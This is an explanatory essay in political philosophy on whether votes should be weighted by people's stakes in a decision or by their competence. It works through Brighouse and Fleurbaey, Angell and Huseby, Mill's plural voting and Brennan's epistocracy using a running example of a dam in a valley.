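# Stakes versus competence as grounds for unequal influence

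## What stakes and competence mean, and when they point to different people

Political philosophers disagree about whether everyone who takes part in a collective decision should have an equal say. Democracies usually follow the rule of one person, one vote. Some philosophers would give more say to the people with the most at stake, and others would give more to the people who judge best.

Suppose a valley votes on whether to build a dam. The farmers downstream would get steady water in dry summers, but if the dam failed they would lose their houses and herds, and perhaps their lives. A hydrologist in a distant city has modelled the river for years and can predict the flood risk better than anyone in the valley, but the decision won't affect her. The farmers have the stronger claim to influence if the people most affected should have more say, while the hydrologist has the stronger claim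 if the best judge should.

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey defend the proportionality principle, which holds that power in a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. An epistocracy gives more political power to people with more political knowledge. John Stuart Mill proposed a mild version in 1861, plural voting, under which every rational adult has a vote and the better educated have several.

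### Influence and formal power

Influence, or weight, is how much one person's vote or judgement counts towards a collective decision. In an ordinary election, all voters have equal weight. At a shareholders' meeting, each share carries one vote, so someone with a thousand shares has a thousand times the weight of someone with one.

A voter's weight can differ from their ability to change a result. Brighouse and Fleurbaey give the example of one voter with a single vote who faces three others with two votes each. If these voters are households on the valley's water board, a motion needs four of the seven votes. Any two of the larger households can pass it without the small one, and one larger household plus the small one has only three votes, so the small household's vote never matters. In a large electorate the difference between weight and power mostly disappears, so Brighouse and Fleurbaey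 are content to work with weights.

Formal power is the influence that the rules give a person, such as a vote, a veto or the right to decide something alone. People also gain influence by persuading others. Suppose the hydrologist explains her flood model at a public meeting and three hundred farmers change their minds. Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't object to that, because her knowledge affects the result through the votes of people who accepted her reasons. They do object when people sway votes through charisma, threats or manipulation. Ideally they would count such influence as part of a person's power, but they concede that nobody has a workable way to measure it, and in practice they apply their principle to formal power.

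Almost everyone in this debate thinks the valley should listen to the hydrologist. The quarrel is over whether it should give her votes.

Taking stakes into account doesn't require changing how votes are counted, either. In *Proportionality in its place*, Tanasoca considers leaving votes unweighted and asking each citizen to give more weight to the interests of the most affected people when she makes up her own mind.

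### What a stake is

A person's stake is how much better or worse her interests fare under one option than under another. If a valley's residents are choosing between a high dam, a low dam and no dam, a farmer may have a large stake in the choice between a high dam and a low one, but almost none in the choice between a low dam and no dam. Brighouse and Fleurbaey insist on measuring stakes separately for each pair of options, because a single "medium" stake for the whole question would be wrong for both of the farmer's comparisons.

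A person's stake in a decision is different from how strongly they feel about it. A farmer on the flood plain who has barely thought about the dam has a larger stake in it than a townsman on high ground who loathes it and writes to the newspaper every week. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say explicitly that strong feelings do not entitle anyone to more power. They also understand interests broadly, in terms of how well a person's life goes, so a large financial holding is not necessarily a large stake.

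Stakes are harder to separate from strength of feeling than that suggests. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, also want weight to depend on how much a decision affects a person. They calculate this from how many of her interests the decision affects, how much it affects them, and how important they are to her. By that last measure, a farmer who intends to stay on her land until she dies has more at stake than a neighbour with identical fields who was already planning to sell. How important an interest is to someone is still different from how strongly she feels on polling day, but an official who had to tell them apart would often have to take her word for it.

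The size of a person's stake also does not show which way she will vote. Two farmers on neighbouring plots may each have an enormous stake in the dam, one because she needs the irrigation and the other because his house would be flooded if the dam broke. Brighouse and Fleurbaey use this point to answer the objection that anyone who could measure stakes would have no need of a vote. An outsider can often tell roughly how much a decision matters to someone, from where she lives for instance, without knowing which option she prefers, so the valley still needs a vote to find out.

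### What competence is

Competence is the probability that a person picks the better option. Someone who tosses a coin between two options has a competence of one half. The idea comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, whose 1785 theorem concerns how often a majority is right when each voter is more likely right than wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that such theorems assume one option is correct, whatever the voters decide.

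A person's chance of being right depends on the kind of question. Someone who is right more often than not about most things can do worse than a coin flip on a particular sort of problem, typically one where the evidence is misleading. If the only rainfall records for the valley come from three unusually dry decades, the hydrologist's excellent general track record may not help her much.

Competence also depends on whom the option is supposed to be better for. It can mean the probability of picking what is best for everyone, or what is best for oneself. The political scientist Nicholas Miller (1994) uses the second meaning for elections in which interests clash, defining a voter's competence as the probability that she votes as she would if she were completely informed. A farmer might be very good at this but very bad at judging what the dam would do for the region.

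Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that technical knowledge helps a person assess whether a chosen means will achieve a chosen goal, but that an expert may have no special understanding of other people's interests, or any wish to advance them. The hydrologist can tell the valley's residents the chance that a given design will fail in fifty years, but her model doesn't measure how much a slightly safer valley is worth to a family that would have to give up its lower fields to get it.

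### The four people in the valley

The table crosses stake with competence at judging the dam's safety, and puts one person in each cell.

| | High competence | Low competence |
|---|---|---|
| **High stake** | A retired dam engineer who now farms below the site | A farmer below the site who has never seen a flood model |
| **Low stake** | The hydrologist in the distant city | A shopkeeper on high ground who knows nothing about rivers |

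Both views rank the engineer above the shopkeeper, but the stakes view ranks the farmer above the hydrologist and the competence view does the reverse. They also disagree, less sharply, about who deserves the same weight as the engineer, which is the farmer if only stakes count and the hydrologist if only competence counts.

The difference between stakes and competence matters because people with a lot to lose don't reliably become good judges. They have a reason to learn, but Miller, following the economist Anthony Downs, points out that this reason is weak in a large vote. Each voter has to spend her own time and effort getting informed, and the chance that her ballot settles the outcome is tiny. A farmer who would study the dam for months if the choice were hers alone may sensibly read nothing when ten thousand others are voting. So there are likely to be many people like the uninformed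 farmer, with high stakes and little knowledge. Miller adds that a little information is often enough for a simple yes or no, which makes the farmer's position less hopeless than it looks.

### One person, one vote, and who gets none

Stakes and competence can both be used to argue for unequal votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* entry calls one person, one vote a "formal" equality and distinguishes it from a more demanding kind, in which people also have an equal part in the discussion and coalition-building before the vote.

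Even the formal kind covers only some people. Brighouse and Fleurbaey observe that every election so far has used unequal weights, because each has given equal weight to a restricted group and zero to everyone outside it. Suppose the river crosses a border just below the valley. The farmers across the border face the same flood but have no vote. Their state can still bargain over the harm, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes Canada can with the United States over acid rain, but this does not give the farmers a vote. The hydrologist has no vote either, and a believer in the proportionality principle would not change that, since on that principle a person with no stake should have no part in the formal decision.

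Children also get zero, though they may live with the dam longer than anyone. The usual reason for excluding them is that they lack competence. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept age as a rough test of competence because a child risks more by getting a right too early than by waiting a little too long, and because most children mature at similar ages, so the rule shames nobody. They oppose ranking adults by competence. Adults also differ in how well they recognise their own and others' interests, but there is no publicly acceptable way to rank them, and a person officially marked as a poor judge would suffer for it.

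Ordinary voting rules therefore already rely on both ideas in an all-or-nothing form, using residence as a rough stand-in for stakes and age as one for competence.

The third position, equality, holds that everyone who has a vote should have an equal one, even when their stakes and competence differ. One argument for it is that people misjudge their own and each other's interests, and that only an equal say lets everyone see that the others treat them as equals. Another is that a neighbour with two votes has a kind of authority over someone with one. The philosopher Niko Kolodny writes that "if a procedure gives anyone a say, it should give everyone an equal say." *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* cites him but argues that people can relate as equals even when votes are weighted by stakes.

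Brighouse and Fleurbaey think citizens' stakes in national elections are comparable and equal votes are therefore acceptable. Equality and the proportionality principle can thus lead to the same result there, but they lead to different results for the dam.

### Common interests and conflicting interests

In a common-interest case, one option is best for everyone, and people differ only in how well they can tell which. Suppose the dam will make every household in the valley better off if it holds and ruin them all if it fails. The farmers would lose more than the shopkeeper, but they all want to build it if and only if it is safe enough. The size of each person's stake doesn't affect which option is right, but how well people judge the dam's safety affects whether they choose correctly, so the hydrologist's claim to extra weight is strongest here. Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow in a footnote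 that giving better-informed voters more power may be acceptable when all voters share the same interests.

In a conflicting-interest case, different options are best for different people. Suppose the dam will certainly hold, and will supply the town with cheap power but flood the lower farms. A hydrologist can't find the option that is best for everybody, because there isn't one. In such cases, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would let the expert have extra influence only through discussion.

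A vote can still go wrong in such a case. Suppose 60 per cent of the voters would do better without the dam and 40 per cent with it, and each voter has a 70 per cent chance of voting for the side that benefits her. On Miller's model, about 54 per cent will vote against the dam (42 from the larger group and 12 by mistake from the smaller), and the majority still gets its way. If instead the larger group votes in its own interests only 55 per cent of the time and the smaller group does so 90 per cent of the time, the vote against falls to 37 per cent and the majority loses. Miller concludes that uneven information does more damage than widespread ignorance.

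Even a well-informed majority may not settle what the valley ought to do, since sixty households may each save a little on electricity while forty lose their homes. The encyclopedia's entry on jury theorems raises this difficulty for any standard under which an outcome is correct when it suits most people, because such a standard depends on how many people gain and not on how much.

Real decisions usually contain both kinds of question, and voters may not agree on which one they are answering. Futility Closet's blog post *Mixed Motives* (2024) reports a 1994 example by the philosopher Jonathan Wolff that can be applied to the valley. Forty per cent of the voters would gain from the dam and vote for their own interest. The other 60 per cent would lose by it but vote for what they think is best for the whole valley, and one in five of them thinks that is the dam. The dam wins with 52 per cent,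 though it serves a minority's interest and only a fifth of the valley believes it serves the common good. Brighouse and Fleurbaey are fairly unworried by public-spirited voting, which they expect on the whole to add to the support for good options. In Wolff's example, most of the public-spirited voters oppose the dam but lose because everyone who would gain from it votes for it.

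## The case for giving more say to those most affected

If a dam would save sixty households a little on electricity but destroy the homes of forty others, and each household votes for its own interest, a majority will approve the dam. Under the proportionality principle, people have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it, so each of the forty households would get more votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey apply the principle to any decision, from scratching one's nose to launching a nuclear weapon.

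The principle addresses both who belongs in the electorate and how much each vote should count, two questions that democratic theorists usually treat separately. Everyone with a stake gets some power, and those with a larger stake get more. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue for the principle on grounds of equal respect, autonomy and the quality of outcomes.

### Three arguments for proportional power

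Many democrats defend equal votes on the ground that citizens owe each other equal respect. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that citizens owe each other equal respect, but reply that the argument assumes everyone has about as much at stake. When that is plainly false, they find equal votes disrespectful because they give people with little to lose power over the forty households. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that giving equal consideration to people's interests in shared matters requires giving them equal power. Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that when stakes differ, equal power lets small interests override large ones. They add that the amount of respect people get matters, as well as whether they get it equally. A country that settled every village's affairs by a nationwide vote would treat its villages equally, but it would show each of them more respect by letting them run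 their own affairs.

The argument from autonomy starts with the idea that a person has more control over her life if she makes the decisions that concern only her than if everyone votes on them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey extend this to shared decisions, arguing that people control more of their lives if they have more say on the things that matter more to them. Equal power over everything would also give people equal autonomy, but very little of it, because the whole community would help decide everyone's affairs.

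Angell and Huseby illustrate the case for weighting votes by stakes with three people and three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to one person and hardly at all to the other two. Each person votes for her own proposal and against the others. With equal votes, all three proposals lose two to one, so nobody gets what she cares about. With votes weighted in proportion to stakes, all three pass, provided that each person has more at stake in her own proposal than the other two people combined. Angell and Huseby admit that real cases are rarely so neat.

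The argument from outcomes is that weighting votes in proportion to stakes leads to better decisions. Suppose a dam would lower the electricity bills of sixty households but destroy the homes of forty others, and that losing a home is twenty times as bad for a household as the savings are good. With proportional weights, the sixty households have 60 votes and the forty have 800. The dam therefore loses the vote, as it should, since it would do more harm than good. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that proportional weights select the option with the best overall outcome when people vote in their own interests.

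Taken alone, the argument from outcomes treats votes only as a means to good results. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think it rests on a more basic principle, that everyone's interests should be effectively represented in proportion to their stakes. Respect and autonomy then require people to represent themselves whenever they can. Young children can't, so trustees should hold their share of power for them. It doesn't follow that parents should get extra votes. Parents may know best what their child needs this year, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey doubt that parents have special insight into children's long-term political interests, and would make the whole electorate the trustee on the main political questions.

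### What the principle explains

One attraction of the principle is that it makes sense of several familiar practices. It supports equal votes in national elections, for example, provided that citizens have roughly equal stakes in them. Christiano argues that they do, because people's interests in a modern state depend so heavily on one another, and on the same public systems, that everyone has about the same amount at stake in how the state is run.

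Angell (2024), in *Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?*, accepts that people's interests are interdependent in this way but denies that their stakes are equal. Someone who dies halfway through a parliament lives with only half of its effects. Parliaments also constrain their successors in practice, so a voter of twenty will live with today's choices for decades longer than a voter of eighty. Angell concludes that there is a presumption in favour of reducing the weight of people's votes as they age. If this is right, the proportionality principle doesn't support equal votes in national elections, and defenders of equal votes need another argument.

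The principle also explains why people make local decisions locally. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that if democracy meant equal power for everyone, the whole world would have to vote on every important question, and dividing political power among nations, regions and towns would make little sense. But they don't think existing borders are right. They think the principle calls for some kind of world government, because many decisions now have worldwide effects.

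Brighouse and Fleurbaey derive both democracy and individual rights from the principle that power should be proportional to stakes, whereas liberals often treat those rights as limits on democracy. Only the person has a stake in what she thinks, where she lives or whether someone beats her, so she should have all the power over these things. When her activities harm other people, they acquire stakes too, so the public may regulate pollution or congestion. Angell suggests that proportionality can also justify a veto for someone with far more at stake than anyone else, such as a person with a severe allergy when friends vote on what to eat.

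Protections for minorities also give more say to those most affected. Second chambers, courts that can strike down laws, and legislators who trade votes all make it harder for a majority with little at stake to impose a heavy loss on a minority. Low turnout can have the same effect. Suppose that 40 per cent of voters have a great deal at stake and the other 60 per cent, who want the opposite outcome, have little. The minority loses if everyone votes, but wins if all its members vote and more than a third of the majority stay at home.

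The principle covers any decision, so it applies inside companies, families and religious groups. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think many of these fail it. A common reply is that members who dislike how a group is run can leave. Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that quitting a job can make someone much worse off, and that in a small group, such as a marriage, being able to leave is useful mainly because it makes the other person listen.

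### Measuring a stake

Brighouse and Fleurbaey use a theory of social justice to determine how to measure how well a person's life goes. Otherwise, they argue, the principle would sometimes work against justice. If stakes were measured in money, for example, a landowner who might lose a tenth of his fortune could get more say than a tenant who might lose everything she had.

They define person *i*'s stake in the choice between options *x* and *y* as

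|f(I*ᵢ*(x)) − f(I*ᵢ*(y))|

Here I*ᵢ*(x) is how well *i*'s interests fare under option *x*, and f is a concave function, one whose graph is a straight line or flattens out as it rises. If it flattens out, the same gain counts for more when it goes to someone worse off, a view philosophers call prioritarian. If f is the square root and interests are scored from 0 to 100, a household that would fall from 16 to 4 has a stake of 4 − 2 = 2. A household that would rise from 81 to 100 has a stake of 10 − 9 = 1, although its score changes more.

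Giving more say to those most affected can mean giving poorer people more votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that votes have depended on wealth before, when those without property couldn't vote, partly because people thought only taxpayers had a stake in politics. They aren't sure that favouring the poor would be a good remedy for today's inequalities, and they expect a just society to have little need of it.

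The account of rights depends on not counting strong feelings as stakes. If disapproval were a stake, neighbours appalled by one family's religion could together outweigh the family. Angell, who favours weighted votes, is less strict. He imagines friends voting on a takeaway and would give one of them extra weight because he grew up in an Italian household and is fed up with Italian food.

### Rival ways of weighting the same vote

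In *Double Voting*, Goodin and Tanasoca (2014) object to dual citizens voting in two countries because they think everyone should have equal power over the world through voting. They would give each person the same amount of voting power to divide among the decisions in which she has a stake. Someone with property in both Australia and the United States could vote in both places, but with only part of a vote in each.

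Angell gives the example of two men who each get 100 votes to last a lifetime. Bart will live through four elections and Art through five, so Bart casts 25 votes each time and Art casts 20. Under one person, one vote, Art would have more power in total, so Goodin and Tanasoca's ideal doesn't support that rule.

Under Angell and Huseby's Independent Proportionality Criterion, a person's weight in a decision depends on how much it affects her compared with everyone else it affects. Her weight does not depend on her votes on other matters or on whether she has more or less than justice requires.

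These proposals can give different results for the dam. Suppose the valley has equal numbers of tenant and landowning households, and everyone votes in their own interests. The dam would lower each tenant household from 16 to 4 on the scale and raise each landowning household from 81 to 100. The valley is also voting this year on its public school and its clinic. Each matters as much to the tenants as the dam does, but neither matters to the landowners, who use private ones. To keep the comparison simple, all the proposals here use the same scale, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey's function is the square root.

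| Rule | Weight of a tenant household | Weight of a landowning household | Tenants' share of the vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 1 | 1 | 50% | Tie |
| Angell and Huseby | 12 | 19 | 39% | Dam built |
| Brighouse and Fleurbaey | 2 | 1 | 67% | No dam |
| Goodin and Tanasoca | 33⅓ | 100 | 25% | Dam built |

Goodin and Tanasoca's rule hurts the tenants because they depend on more public services and so have to spread their votes across more decisions. If the landowners had equally large stakes in decisions in three other valleys, they could put only 25 votes each on this dam, and the tenants would win, even though those other decisions have nothing to do with whether the dam is a good idea.

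Angell and Huseby make a similar criticism. They imagine that Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden, both fall in love with people in Australia and begin to care about its border rules. Because France is more powerful than Sweden, Albert already has more power over the world, so equalising that power means giving him a smaller vote in Australia than Brita, even though the Australian rules affect them equally. Angell and Huseby think this confuses having equal voting power with having equal control over one's own life.

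Angell and Huseby's rule is closer to Brighouse and Fleurbaey's than it appears in the table. They hold that autonomy matters more for people who have little of it, which would raise the tenants' weight, though they don't say by how much. If the tenants' interests counted for 1.6 times as much, the dam proposal would fail under Angell and Huseby's rule too.

Some of their criticisms of Brighouse and Fleurbaey seem mistaken. They describe the proposal as weighting people by how far they are from what justice entitles them to, and object that someone slightly short of her due would then outweigh someone who has her due, even if the decision barely affected the first and could wreck the second's plans for life. But the formula measures the difference that the decision makes. With square roots, a household that would rise from 81 to 100 gets about eighteen times the weight of one that would rise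 from 81 to 82. Only someone extremely badly off would get much weight from a small change.

Angell and Huseby also doubt that extra votes for disadvantaged people would make society more just. A poor man with mistaken ideas about justice might help elect a candidate whose policies made him poorer, which would give him more votes to re-elect her. They conclude that the weights would have to depend on how people will vote. But a rule like that would fix the result in advance, and the poor man could make the same mistake with an equal vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that voters make mistakes and rely on public discussion to correct them.

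### Objections to stakes as a ground

Some critics deny that having a stake entitles anyone to a say. *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* (Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen 2021) argues against three arguments for including everyone a decision affects: that it protects their interests, makes them self-governing and increases welfare. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* (Miklosi 2012) objects that such arguments don't make clear enough what is wrong with being affected by other people's decisions.

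A baker may lose her livelihood when a second bakery opens across the road, but few people think she should have a vote on whether it opens. Her loss may be as large as a farmer's, so the size of the stake can't explain why he should get a vote on the dam and she shouldn't get one on the bakery. Brighouse and Fleurbaey could say that a just society lets people open shops, but then the theory of justice would explain the difference, rather than the size of the stakes.

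In *Should all votes have equal weight?*, Lebrun replies that critics' objections are valid but already apply to the choice to vote. Once a group has chosen to vote, he argues, consistency requires it to weight each person's vote by how much the decision affects them. This reply might handle the baker case, since the town shouldn't be voting on the bakery at all. It helps Brighouse and Fleurbaey less, because their principle is supposed to cover every decision.

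People disagree about what makes a life go well and about how much priority the worst-off should get. In the table, the dam fails when the weights are calculated with square roots. With no priority for the worst-off, Brighouse and Fleurbaey's weights would be 12 and 19, and the dam would pass. Whoever chooses the function can therefore decide the vote. Angell and Huseby object that this method of weighting builds in one answer before anyone has voted, when people who disagree about justice should settle the disagreement democratically.

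Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that many theories of justice let people's own views largely determine what their interests are. They add that people have an interest in running their own lives and in being recognised as able to, so a theory of justice should itself explain when to let a democratic result stand. This makes the disagreement part of the theory of justice but does not resolve it. They admit that the case of women who support decisions that keep them subordinate is especially hard.

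The objection applies to other rules too. Applying Angell and Huseby's criterion requires a view about which interests matter and how much, and one person, one vote rests on the assumption that differences in stakes don't matter. The objection is also less troubling when the differences are large and obvious. Brighouse and Fleurbaey regard the principle as a guide that needn't be mathematically exact, and almost any view of a good life implies that losing a home is worse than paying a little more for electricity. The choice of view matters much more when weighing a small loss to a poor household against a bigger gain to a rich one.

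Whoever chooses the options can change people's stakes. Suppose the valley's residents vote between a high dam and a low dam, and both would flood the same hamlet. On Brighouse and Fleurbaey's formula, the people in the hamlet have no stake in the choice and so get no votes, although they will lose everything either way. They would have had the most votes if "no dam" had been on the ballot.

Angell avoids this result by comparing each option with how things are now, since both dams would leave the hamlet worse off than it is. But this comparison creates a problem when every option leaves a group as it is. Angell considers a small minority that both main parties ignore. Its members seem to have no stake in the election and so no vote, which makes it even easier for the parties to ignore them. Angell replies that such cases are probably rare, because a minor party that cares about the group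 gives its members a stake even if the party can't win. One could instead compare the options with everything the country could do, or with what people are morally entitled to.

Each of these replies has a drawback. Under the first, the minority's votes still depend on whoever decides which parties can stand. If the comparison is with everything a country could do, almost anyone in the world may have a stake in its elections. Comparing the options with what people are entitled to brings back the disagreement about justice.

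Some people have more interests than others, or more expensive ones, and it seems wrong to give them more power for that reason. Goodin and Tanasoca compare having many interests to having expensive tastes. Angell and Huseby reply that voting power isn't scarce across different issues, since you lose nothing when I have a say in something that doesn't affect you. They are right, but when a decision affects both of us, giving my vote extra weight reduces your share of the influence.

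Angell and Huseby also deny that their criterion would let the rich dominate. A billionaire may have a lot of money at stake in a new factory, but there are often many other people who care about housing, wildlife or places to walk. A few poor people who would lose a site central to their traditional way of life might together have more at stake than the billionaire. Angell and Huseby accept that some rich people would still have more influence overall than some poor people. They assume, without arguing for it, that any sensible version of their view would exclude interests in harming others.

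Polluters are a harder case, because it isn't obvious that their interests are unjust. In June 2021, 51.6 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a carbon tax. In *If You Polluted, You’re Included*, Paaske and Mainz ask what would have happened if each person's number of votes had depended on how much tax they stood to pay. They imagine two equally well-off cousins. Paul flies to family dinners and drives a hired Hummer for fun, while Vera keeps her emissions as low as she can. Paul would get far more votes than Vera, and she could catch up only by polluting more.

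Paaske and Mainz reject the obvious remedy, which is to ignore whatever part of Paul's stake comes from polluting more than his fair share. If his fair share would earn him one vote and his actual emissions earn him five, he would go back to one. But Vera pollutes less than her fair share, so she would still have fewer votes than Paul. And if the tax pays for all the damage his emissions cause, it is hard to say that he has done anything wrong. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All Affected Principle* suggests counting only people's essential interests in developing themselves and determining their own lives. This would probably exclude a stake that comes from driving the Hummer, but it might not exclude one that comes from a long drive to work.

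Paaske and Mainz recognise that the example leaves out much of what is at stake in a carbon tax. Climate change also affects people, and Vera might have more votes than Paul if she lived closer to the sea. The authors set this aside because nobody can measure it well enough to use in a real referendum, and because many of the people with the most to lose live abroad or haven't been born yet. Even with the effects of climate change counted, they find it strange that Paul could gain votes by polluting more.

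The same problem arises for any stake that people can increase by their own choices. A developer who wanted the dam could buy farms below it before the vote to gain extra weight in it. The valley could prevent this by measuring stakes as they were before anyone proposed the dam. That wouldn't solve the problem in Paul's case, because he was already driving the Hummer.

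## The case for giving more say to those who judge best

If a developer could get extra votes by buying a farm below the dam to increase their stake, most people would call it cheating. Getting extra votes by studying to become more competent seems much less objectionable. In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill wanted even the poorest person to be able to earn extra votes by passing an examination.

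### Mill's plural voting

Mill expected Britain to give nearly everyone the vote eventually, and he saw two dangers in this. Manual labourers would be the great majority of voters, and he thought most of them too poorly educated to judge national questions. They might also use their majority to pass laws that served their own class at everyone else's expense.

Mill's answer was to separate having a say from having an equal say. Anyone with a direct interest in a decision has a claim to a voice in it, and a person may follow her own opinion in matters that concern only her, however foolish it is. But when two people share an interest and disagree, one of them has to give way, and Mill thought it less unjust for the worse judge to yield to the better. In an election nobody has to yield completely, because everyone's opinion can count and some can count for more. Mill would therefore give a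 vote to everyone with a stake, and more votes to those who judge better. The hydrologist in the distant city would get no vote on the dam, but the retired engineer who farms below it might get several.

Mill admitted that nobody can reliably tell which of two individuals is wiser, but thought one could roughly compare large groups. He would have preferred a general examination, but Britain had none that he trusted, so he proposed to go by occupation. Employers, he claimed, are on average more intelligent than labourers, foremen more than the workers under them, and bankers and merchants more than shopkeepers. People in the higher of these occupations might get two or more votes each once they had done the job successfully for perhaps three years, so that nobody could take one up in name only for the sake of the votes. Extra votes would also go to members of the learned professions, university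 graduates, and people who passed the local examinations that Oxford and Cambridge had set up.

Mill opposed giving extra votes for wealth. Richer people were better educated on average, but luck had too much to do with who became rich, and he thought a privilege for the rich would discredit the idea of giving educated people extra votes. But some well-off Britons could already vote in two constituencies, and he would have let them continue until someone devised a better test of education.

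Mill's one absolute limit was that the people with extra votes, together with the class that most of them came from, must never be able to outvote everyone else. He wanted every class to be "strong enough to make reason prevail, but not strong enough to prevail against reason." Suppose a district has 1,000 voters, of whom 100 have extra votes and another 150 belong to the same class but have one vote each. The other 750 also have one vote each. If the 100 had seven votes each, their class would have 850 votes and could outvote the other 750 voters, so Mill's limit would allow them six at most.

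Mill's argument from wisdom fits only one of his two worries. Giving better judges more weight makes sense when voters share an interest. Class legislation, however, is a problem of conflicting interests, and there the extra votes protect an outnumbered minority whether or not its members judge well. An employer with three votes on a law limiting working hours isn't obviously a better judge of what is good for everyone. Mill takes the employer's job as evidence of intelligence, but that job also gives the employer interests that conflict with those of the workers.

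Mill thought it far worse to exclude people than to give others more votes. He compared people without a vote to the audience in a courtroom, whom no lawyer tries to persuade. They have little reason to follow politics, and those in power can ignore them. Yet he would have denied the vote to anyone who couldn't copy a sentence and do a simple sum, anyone who paid no taxes, and anyone who had received poor relief in the previous five years. Only the literacy and arithmetic test has much to do with competence. The poor relief rule would take the vote from the people with the most at stake in how the parish treats the poor.

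John Stuart Mill saw plural voting as more than a stopgap. He would have opposed equal votes even if they led to good government, because he believed that people form their values partly from their country's constitution and would learn from equal votes that ignorance deserves as much power as knowledge. Defenders of equality agree that voting rules teach citizens how to regard each other, which is why they want equal votes.

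### Brennan's competence principle

The philosopher Jason Brennan is the most prominent defender of epistocracy today. *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (Brennan 2011) starts with three juries. One convicts a man without listening to the evidence, another because its members believe a conspiracy theory, and the third because he is a Muslim. Brennan thinks the man has no duty to accept any of these verdicts, and that the state would wrong him by enforcing them.

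A careless jury wrongs the defendant even if its verdict happens to be correct. Brennan imagines a doctor who asks a witch doctor which drug to prescribe, and the witch doctor finds the answer in a bowl of alphabet soup. The doctor has wronged the patient even if the soup spells out the right drug. A good record doesn't excuse the jury either, because the care it took in other trials does nothing for this defendant.

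Brennan's competence principle generalises from these cases. According to this principle, it is unjust to use force to take away people's lives, liberty or property, or to change their prospects significantly, when the decision was made by incompetent or morally unreasonable people, or in an incompetent or unreasonable way. *Against Democracy* (2016) adds that the decision-makers must act in good faith. Competence in this sense includes how a person reaches her choice as well as her probability of picking the better option.

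Governments force decisions on people too, and these can ruin lives. Since voters choose who governs, Brennan applies the principle to them. A majority that votes at random, from wishful thinking, or out of racism wrongs everyone who has to live with the result, including the children and resident foreigners who had no vote.

In this argument, stakes matter only as a reason to demand competence from whoever decides. A careless choice of flag does too little harm for anyone to need protection from it. The defendant in a criminal trial has more at stake than anyone else in the room, yet he has no vote on the verdict, and hardly anyone thinks he should. This is awkward for the proportionality principle, which seems to imply that he should have a large say. Brighouse and Fleurbaey could reply that a guilty man's interest in escaping punishment shouldn't count, but an innocent man's interest in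 going free surely should. A better reply may be that everybody knows how the defendant would vote, so his vote would be no evidence of whether he did it.

The philosopher David Estlund objects to epistocracy on the ground that knowing better doesn't make anyone the boss. Brennan agrees, and says he is only arguing that incompetent people shouldn't be bosses. But his principle condemns badly made decisions, and he needs a further argument against giving badly informed people the vote. A large electorate with many ignorant members could still decide well if their mistakes cancelled out. Brennan replies that in real elections they don't. He adds that discovering racists on a jury would undermine its verdict even if some jurors were fair-minded.

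*Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* accepts that voters need more competence when more depends on the vote, but defends votes for everyone on the grounds that excluding the incompetent can't guarantee a competent decision. It proposes that political parties instead offer only sound programmes, which would make it easy to vote competently.

Munn, in *Against Democracy Epistocracy*, objects that people who fail a voting exam would also have other people's decisions forced on them, so the injustice would only move to a different group. That isn't quite fair to Brennan, whose main complaint is that careless decisions expose people to undue risk. If an exam led to more careful decisions, the people who failed it would be safer too. But they would face the risk Mill described, that politicians would have no reason to care about them.

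Brennan (2016) thinks losing the vote matters less than it seems, because a single vote protects nobody. He writes that if everyone in his country turned against him, his political rights would give him "no more protection than a bucket provides against a flood". He then imagines a test that 95 per cent of citizens pass. He is right about one person's vote, but the 5 per cent who fail could together decide a close election. If they share interests, taking away their votes means no party needs to compete for them.

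Brennan admits that any voter exam would misjudge some people. A woman who knows nothing about the candidates but follows the advice of her well-informed sister may vote well and still fail the exam. He thinks a well-run exam would be about as unjust as a voting age, which also misjudges some people, and much less unjust than enforcing the verdicts of careless juries. Anyone prepared to study could pass, and he would let even a three-year-old prodigy vote. His comparison leaves out Brighouse and Fleurbaey's point that an exam, unlike an age rule, would shame some adults by officially marking them as poor judges.

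Munn also points out that democracies already require a little competence of voters. Australian law, for example, excludes people of "unsound mind" who can't understand what voting means. The disagreement is therefore about how much competence to require, and Munn complains that Brennan never says.

### How much voters know

The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys a nationally representative sample of American adults about their constitution every year. *Americans' Knowledge of Civics Increases, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 70 per cent of the 1,684 people questioned in August 2025 could name all three branches of government. The *Annenberg Civics Knowledge Survey* (2026) found that 35 per cent could not, a statistically insignificant change. When asked which rights the First Amendment protects, 73 per cent named freedom of speech, but no other right was named by more than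 half. Mulligan writes in *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century* that fewer than a quarter of Britons can name their Member of Parliament, and that three-quarters of Americans know almost nothing about public policy or are systematically misinformed about it.

These figures change quickly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans' Civics Knowledge Drops on First Amendment and Branches of Government* (2022) found that fewer than half of those surveyed that year could name the three branches. Scores had been higher in the previous two years, when impeachments and the pandemic kept the branches in the news. Americans' political judgement is unlikely to have risen and fallen that much in so short a time.

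Ignorance would do little harm if uninformed people's mistakes were random, so evidence that voters err in the same direction matters more to Brennan than evidence that they are uninformed. He cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that the public is systematically wrong about which economic policies would serve its ends. He also cites the political scientist Scott Althaus, who estimates that a well-informed public would want systematically different policies, and Andrew Healy's finding that voters punish incumbents for bad weather.

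Brennan goes too far in concluding that, if Caplan and Althaus are right, voters choose leaders and policies worse than chance would. A public that is wrong about trade may still be right to vote out a corrupt government, and a difference between informed and uninformed preferences doesn't show that the uninformed are wrong more than half the time. Munn adds that a competent voter might want things other than good economic results. Someone could knowingly accept slower growth for the sake of social justice.

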